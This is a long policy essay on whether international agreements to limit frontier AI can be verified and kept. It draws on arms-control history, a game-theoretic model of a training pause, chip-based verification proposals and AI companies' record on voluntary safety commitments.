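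Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them.

The arms races in these cases and in the Cold War account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that arming, since the rivals also had political reasons to continue.

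An AI agreement would face the same problem. Inspectors might copy a model's weights, and even an inspector who only counts the chips in a data centre learns what to sabotage. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether each side was complying, but both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret.

### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

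| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are widely used in both sectors. The only agreement they found in this category was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

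A technology can move into the dead zone as it develops. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily. By the late 1970s armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and the Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle as one.

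AI was not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to belong in the dead zone. The same model can find security flaws for a bank or for an army, and outside observers cannot tell which. AI is also spreading through so many military and commercial systems that access to its inner workings could expose secrets about all of them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess, although a victim could then respond only after the harm was done.

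This is a good argument against expecting inspectors to separate military from civilian AI. It is weaker against a limit on frontier training, because inspectors would not need to make that distinction if the rule covered every large training run. Frontier training also needs large data centres, which are much easier to find than software. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, and inspections could still expose secrets.

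### How the superpowers counted missiles

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles. It could already see Soviet launch sites by satellite, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military. So American negotiators asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused.

By the early 1970s most long-range missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States and the Soviet Union could now count missile launchers from space, and in 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze their number without inspections. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Coe and Vaynman give most of the credit to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that missiles had become easier to tell from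 space rockets. Both probably mattered, since sharper photographs would not have helped much if missiles and space rockets had still looked alike.

The SALT I freeze limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, but not the warheads hidden inside the missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on each missile. An AI agreement based on counting chips would similarly leave countries free to build more capable systems by improving their algorithms.

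The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors could also watch the gates of one missile factory in each country. The Americans devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended ten years later.

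The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 provided for about a dozen kinds of inspection. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Each missile had its own identification number, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries had made 328 inspections under New START when the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

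These treaties ended for political reasons as well as because of cheating. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The two governments extended New START for five years when it was due to expire in February 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

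Critics of arms control think its main weakness is the response to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it often keeps observing an agreement long after its opponent has stopped. The INF case fits this complaint fairly well, but the five-year delay was not disastrous because a new type of Russian cruise missile could not disarm a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. A secret advance in AI might leave much less time to respond.

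### A response window that shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause frontier development for 36 months. The follower starts six months behind. At first it gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader and the rest from its own research.

If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Each month it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap by learning from the leader, so it learns less as the gap narrows. The leader therefore has 12 months from the start of the cheating to respond, minus any time it needs to restart its own programme.

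When both countries pause, the gap between their best models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so how fast a cheating country could do research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would need only 5.7 months. Comparing the two countries' best models during the pause would not reveal that the time needed to catch up is shrinking.

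Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter the follower from cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it resumes racing and both get 1.0. If *q* is the probability of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which is no better than complying once *q* reaches about 32 percent.

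A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach that 32 percent. If monitoring turns up evidence of cheating *m* times a month on average, the chance of finding some within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* has to be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperating instead of racing raises it by only 1.5, so neither country will accept a loss larger than that. The window therefore has to be at least 6.89 months.

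| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so each is better off with the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained. The two countries could still detect cheating well enough to deter it, but they would not want to pay for the detection.

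The parties could make the agreement last longer by also promising to do equal amounts of safety research and checking that they do. In Gan's example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which makes complying more valuable and keeps cooperation supportable until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, keeping cooperation supportable until month 31.8. A party that started cheating then would not have time to catch up before the scheduled end of the pause. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not supportable even at the start.

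Rivals with similar computing power have less time to detect and answer cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail from the start unless monitoring became cheaper.

These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. The values the two governments place on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is purely illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes a rate of growth for computing power and gives the follower 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

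The example uses lower risks than Gan's own simulation produces. If both countries race from the start, the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent in the example but 80 percent in the simulation. At 80 percent, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. With the simulated risks, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

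Being overtaken may also matter less than the example assumes. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced AI first. So the follower gains a decisive advantage only if it can exploit its temporary lead.

A 32 percent chance of catching a cheat removes the incentive to cheat if the rival has exactly the payoffs in the example, but a government might also want better protection, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting the rival's chance of success to 10 percent from the start would cost about 5.2 on Gan's formula, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

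The exact number of months therefore means little, but the finding that the window shrinks is more robust. It holds whenever a cheater's computing power keeps growing while the frontier stands still. A freeze on new chips would stop the shrinking caused by this growth, though better algorithms could still shorten the window.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were doing only what the agreement allowed and that nobody was hiding others. Most proposals start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main reasons: frontier training requires huge amounts of it, and large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

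Some of this work could begin at once. Governments could search for data centres by satellite and use manufacturers' sales records to trace chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could immediately visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These methods need little new technology, but governments have to let the inspectors in.

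Chips could also help prove where they are. A nearby server would send a chip a signal and time its signed reply. A fast enough reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This would reduce the need for visits, provided nobody could tamper with the chip or steal its signing key.

A developer could keep detailed records of each training run so that inspectors can check what the chips are computing. Inspectors would repeat a short, randomly chosen part of the calculation and see whether they got the same result. If they did this on their own computers, they could copy the model, but if they used the developer's computers, the developer might fake the result.

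*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run such calculations without revealing their contents. It would work with special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. Like the sensor at the missile factory, this arrangement would let each side answer a narrow question without exposing other secrets. According to the paper, it could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The paper describes much weaker prospects for verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons, for political as well as technical reasons.

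Another approach is to build monitoring into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and report whether the chip was following agreed rules. Because rivals would suspect each other of building in secret weaknesses, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results.

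Factories would need inspectors too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). A few compromised devices would probably get through, which might be enough to steal a model but not to train a frontier one. Aarne and Petrie also warn that existing commercial security designs would often not be good enough for this purpose, and accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain.

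A government with access could count a rival's known chips today, but it could not yet check the rival's training runs with the same confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that suitable monitoring equipment is one to two years away. Neither the United States nor China has publicly agreed to admit the other's inspectors.

### Plan A and the chips nobody finds

The most detailed proposal for using such methods is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, says in its *AI 2040* announcement that the scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

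*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They declare their computing power and temporarily halt new training runs, perhaps by checking that chips run only existing models. Development then resumes under a shared ceiling that both countries raise together. In 2035 they pause development at systems about as able as the best human experts, and they use those systems for safety research until it restarts in 2040.

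During this verified pause, training takes place only in audited data centres, inspectors count the chips, and AI research is open to both sides. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers know their customers. Inspectors at the chip factories would send all new chips to approved sites. A secret project might get the remaining 1.5 percent, but the group calculates that it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

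Gan's example is less reassuring, but it concerns the more modest goal of catching up with the paused frontier. It assumes that a cheat can run its whole research programme in secret. With only 1.5 percent of the computing power, the cheat's research would run at about an eighth of the speed. If it kept learning from the leader at the same rate, Gan's formulas imply that it would reach the paused frontier in about two years instead of one. The extra year is a great improvement, but two years is still well short of the five-year pause.

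Openness adds to this risk because a secret project can also use published research. Plan A therefore slows the search for better algorithms and relies mainly on adding chips, which inspectors can count.

Some critics think this does not go nearly far enough. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers may find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case monitoring large data centres would not help, and wants restrictions on publishing AI research. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, so a small laboratory would probably not get far. A third said that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such an algorithm and could run it in secret.

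Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds that the largest decentralised run so far was about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. This is reassuring for now, but an agreement meant to last until 2040 has to allow for improvements in decentralised training. The post accepts that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, a deal between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible. The plan's supporters present this as a reason to finish the safety work within a decade or two rather than give up the pause.

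The two governments may also disagree about what an inspection finding means. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job, and people disagree about whether to allow it. The plan would discourage open defection by placing each side's newest data centres where the other could destroy them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disagreements short of destroying the data centres.

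Gan's example leaves out this kind of dispute, because every finding in it is true and the other side restarts at once. If the two governments spent even two months deciding whether a finding was real, the supportable part of the pause would shrink from 18.9 months to 10.9.

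## Do norms hold when interests pull the other way?

Many international promises have no inspectors to check that they are kept. Advocates of norms expect reputation and habit to secure much of the compliance that inspectors would. Researchers have tried to measure how often governments and companies keep such promises when doing so goes against their interests.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure treaties' effects. The researchers searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies, which covered 53 treaties, according to a co-author in Nautilus' *Do International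 Treaties Work*.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. They found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. They also found signs that treaties achieved less when more countries took part in the negotiations.

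One result more favorable to norms is that studies measuring a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than those measuring it from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that successful treaties work mainly through social pressure and the experience of negotiating, and less through law. That may be right, but governments might also sign treaties when they are already changing their policies.

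The lack of a measurable benefit also doesn't show that these treaties had no benefit, because researchers have not studied many of them rigorously. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties that they expect to keep, in which case the finding on enforcement would overstate the effect of penalties.

### What a high compliance rate hides

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states usually keep their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and unforeseen events, and recommended discussion and practical help instead of punishment. If they were right, governments could worry much less about punishing states that broke an AI agreement.

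Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose easy ones. They compared this to local orchestras whose rehearsals have been cut. The orchestras may make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that made no cuts, because they have switched to easier music. A school board member who only counted mistakes might wrongly conclude that rehearsals are a waste of money.

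An agreement can therefore have a high compliance rate and no effect. Suppose 60 of 100 governments have no use for a weapon and the other 40 want it. If only the 60 sign a ban, every member complies but the ban changes nothing. If ten of the 40 also sign and half of those cheat, compliance falls to 93 percent (65 of 70), but the ban now has an effect, because five governments have given up a weapon they wanted.

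Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger threats because states gain more by cheating on them. In their numerical example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

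The record of arms control fits this fairly well. SALT II, the American–Soviet agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so complying took little sacrifice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 demanded much more, and its members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons, and Japan secretly broke the rules on a larger scale. In trade, governments strengthened the penalties as they made the rules more demanding. Downs and colleagues concede that the INF and START treaties look like exceptions, since both made deep cuts with no formal means of enforcement, but the Soviet system was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

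Biden and Xi's promise in Lima about nuclear launches resembles the ban that only 60 states signed, so we would learn very little from years of perfect compliance with the promise.

Some scholars think this argument goes too far. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that the states which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments were largely those already prepared to follow it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply by Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins, disputes her statistics and adds that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. For example, a government might sign because compliance is easy, then find it awkward to back out when compliance becomes hard. That is when a norm is tested, and the three cases below reached that point in different ways.

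### A secret programme under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted they added much to its nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on turning anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons.

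In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, about twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Western inspectors never got into the main Russian military laboratories, so nobody outside Russia can be sure that the work stopped completely.

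Soviet motives matter for AI. If Soviet leaders believed the Americans had really stopped, they cheated because they preferred having the weapons alone to joint restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the United States was cheating too. In that case the two sides may have been closer to a stag hunt, and inspections might have helped. Under either explanation, a norm without inspections failed.

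This is probably the most worrying precedent for a norm against dangerous AI training. A data centre, like a biological weapons laboratory, can be used for legitimate or forbidden work with much the same equipment, and a government can describe the forbidden work as legitimate.

### The landmine ban

More than 160 countries joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, and they have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although they rose again with later wars. The treaty doesn't account for the whole fall, since some wars had ended, but it required members to clear mined land and encouraged donors to pay for it.

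The Mine Ban Treaty's influence on countries that never joined is more striking, because they had promised nothing. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen may still do so, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. The United States never joined, but it barely used the mines after 1991. In 2014 President Barack Obama ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean peninsula, saying he wanted to bring American practice closer to the treaty. Some of this restraint was easy, because a military with precision weapons needs mines less than a poorer one does.

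Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it harder for members of the Mine Ban Treaty to comply with it. Russia, which is not a member, used mines on a huge scale. In 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a member. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, and all five had left by late February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a country at war withdraw.

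Selection explains part of this. Finland refused to join until 2012 because it relied on mines to defend its long border with Russia, and Poland ratified the treaty the same year. Both joined when the danger seemed low and left when it returned. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, so the threat alone does not explain why countries left, though Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's.

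The five countries that left did so openly, after the six months' notice that the treaty requires, while the Soviet Union gave no warning. Such notice would be valuable in an AI agreement, where a rival may have only months to respond. But a government that expected to gain a decisive lead would have a strong reason to act without warning, as the Soviet Union did.

### Asilomar and the power of the grant

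Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves more successfully. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, publicly asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

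About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They matched precautions to risk. Safer experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and scientists were not to do the most dangerous ones for the time being.

This was a small sacrifice, since most researchers lost some months and then went back to work under rules their own colleagues had written. They also had reason to fear stricter limits. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress considered national legislation the following year.

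Much of the remaining pressure to comply came from funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for a large share of American academic biology, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to check compliance. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and the NIH later took away some of his funding.

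Competition between scientists strained the rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they later destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier. Privately funded companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they would. The pressure eased as the NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s, after further research suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than feared.

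Frontier AI developers depend much less on government grants, so no agency has the same power over them. A government could perhaps attach similar conditions to chips, public contracts or permits for data centres. Asilomar is also a poor guide to rivalry between states. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda. A few Soviet scientists attended while their government was building the biological weapons programme that Yeltsin later admitted to.

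### How far AI companies have kept their word

AI companies have made the same kind of promise, and independent reviewers have begun to score how well they keep it. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect them from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

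The Seoul commitments of 2024 asked companies to publish a framework for handling severe risks. Twenty companies had signed by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories named in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) had published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

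The third study, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh the indicators.

| | What it scored | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments, 16 companies | OpenAI, 83% | Average 53% | Apple, 13% |
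| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the safety frameworks, 12 companies | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices, 9 companies | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 (C+) | Median 0.88 (D−) | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |

These scores measure different things, so the drop from 53 to 18 percent does not mean that companies got worse. A company may also do more than it publishes, especially on security, where disclosure could help thieves. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well without following its own framework.

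Within the White House scores, companies did best where the commitment matched what they already wanted to do, as Downs and colleagues would predict. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Eleven had published nothing that satisfied any of the three questions on protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

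The hardest promise at Seoul was to hold back a model that was too risky. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made little sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

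The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Google DeepMind's framework now lets the company consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues point out that if several companies judge their risks relative to each other's in this way, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

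A company in a stag hunt would also make its restraint depend on its rivals, so these changes do not prove that the companies have lost interest in safety. Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down together. But the original pledge, which was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else, lasted less than three years.

### What would show that a norm works

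Advocates of norms reply that a norm can have an effect even if some states or companies violate it. People commit murder in every country, and nobody concludes that laws against murder are useless. Advocates also cite how violators behave. In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice observed that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct as an exception to that rule. The Soviet Union invented a story about bad meat rather than claim a right to make anthrax weapons. Anthropic published a long explanation when it changed its policy, which it would hardly have needed to do if nobody cared about the old policy.

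This is reasonable evidence that a norm exists, but weaker evidence that the norm protects anyone. The Soviet government evidently thought that admitting to biological weapons would harm its interests, and it built them anyway. To show that a norm changes behavior, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

One way is to compare the trend before and after. Another study led by Hoffman, *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, did this for the 2003 tobacco treaty. Global cigarette consumption per person was already falling before the treaty, and the study found no significant change in the rate of decline afterwards. Researchers can also compare similar states inside and outside a treaty, or a banned weapon with a similar legal one. For example, the Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. If armies gave up anti-personnel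 mines faster, falling military demand for mines in general could not easily explain the difference.

The Seoul commitments pass a rough version of this test, at least for publishing frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, so the commitments don't explain those. The other nine companies published later, most of them in the weeks around the agreed deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. That timing is hard to explain without the promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, have published no framework, but neither have the signatories Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

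Those company frameworks may matter more than their low scores suggest because, according to GovAI, they provided a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. This gives a voluntary norm some of the enforcement that Hoffman and colleagues found useful. But the fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less.

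No comparable evidence exists yet for restraint. Such evidence would require a company to hold back a model that crossed a clear threshold it had set in advance, while a rival released an equally capable one. OpenAI's two-week pause in training GPT-6 Astra would be some evidence if a published threshold had forced it. Researchers would also need to know what the company had planned to do before it made the commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell which actions the commitment caused.

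## Do negotiated deals last, and do they reduce the danger?

Advocates of bargaining expect specific concessions to hold better than general promises. The United States has made such bargains with rivals over dangerous technology before, and the results varied widely. It bought uranium from Russian warheads, offered North Korea reactors and fuel oil in return for a nuclear freeze, agreed with China to stop commercial cyber theft, and joined other powers in lifting sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear program.

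| | Russia, 1993 | North Korea, 1994 | China, 2015 | Iran, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The rival gave** | 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, diluted into reactor fuel | A freeze on plutonium production | A promise not to steal trade secrets for its companies | Limits on enriching and storing uranium |
| **The US gave** | Payment for each delivery | Fuel oil, and a promise of reactors and better relations | The same promise, and no new sanctions for the time being | Relief from sanctions |
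| **Checks** | Monitors and sensors at Russian plants | Inspectors at the frozen sites | None agreed | Inspectors and continuous monitoring |
| **How long it held** | 20 years, to completion | 8 years | At most about 3 years | About 2 years until the US left |
| **Why it ended** | Russia had delivered everything | Secret enrichment, then a US decision to stop the oil | Disputed | US withdrawal |
| **Danger removed** | A large stock of surplus bomb material, for good | Years of plutonium production | Perhaps some theft | Most of Iran's stockpile, for a few years |

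### Payment on delivery

Thomas Neff, a researcher at MIT, proposed the uranium purchase in 1991, when Western governments feared that thieves or hostile states might get hold of Soviet bomb material. Russian plants diluted the uranium from about 90 percent fissile isotope to the 4 or 5 percent that power stations use. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), then a state-owned company, bought the diluted uranium and sold it to American utilities.

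At full speed Russia diluted 30 tonnes a year, or 6 percent of the total, so neither side ever had to trust the other with much. Each could also respond quickly to a breach. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004), a State Department official's account of the deal, describes how American trade rules kept Russia from selling the natural uranium in the fuel, which made up about a third of the fuel's value. Russia interrupted its shipments. By the end of 1999 they were about 19 tonnes behind schedule, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the GAO, the US government's auditors. Congress provided $325 million for the uranium that Russia had not been paid for, the two governments agreed on how to handle later deliveries, and shipments resumed.

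American monitors visited the Russian plants and watched workers turn uranium from warheads into fuel. Instruments on the outside of the pipes measured how enriched the uranium was and how fast it flowed. Russian monitors could visit the American plants that received the fuel to check that nobody used it for weapons.

The deal also gained powerful defenders. USEC closed one of its two plants and came to rely on Russia for half its supply, and the fuel generated about 10 percent of American electricity. In Russia, the sales brought in almost 3 percent of federal revenue in 1999, according to Pavlov and Rybachenkov's *Looking Back*. That year a nationalist party asked the Duma, the lower house of parliament, to consider withdrawing from the deal. Rybachenkov, who represented the Foreign Ministry at the hearing, argued that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and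 that its nuclear industry needed the money. The Duma rejected the proposal.

The deal also faced opposition from American uranium producers, who employed fewer than 1,200 people but used trade law to obstruct it for years. After the government privatised USEC in 1998, an article from the Arms Control Association warned that the company would earn more if the deal failed. When USEC asked for compensation the following year, the government began interviewing possible replacements, and the company dropped its request. Commercial interests helped to sustain the purchase only because officials kept managing them.

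The uranium deal also partly addressed the problem that a buyer has nothing left to withhold after the last instalment. In 2008 the two governments agreed to let Russia supply up to 20 percent of the American market for ordinary reactor fuel from 2014, and by early 2013 Russia had contracts worth about $6 billion. It therefore had a good commercial reason to complete the final deliveries.

The 500 tonnes would have been enough for about 20,000 warheads, but Russia had already decided it did not need them. The purchase did much more to prevent theft than to limit Russia's forces. Russia declined to extend the deal, saying it needed its remaining surplus for its own power industry.

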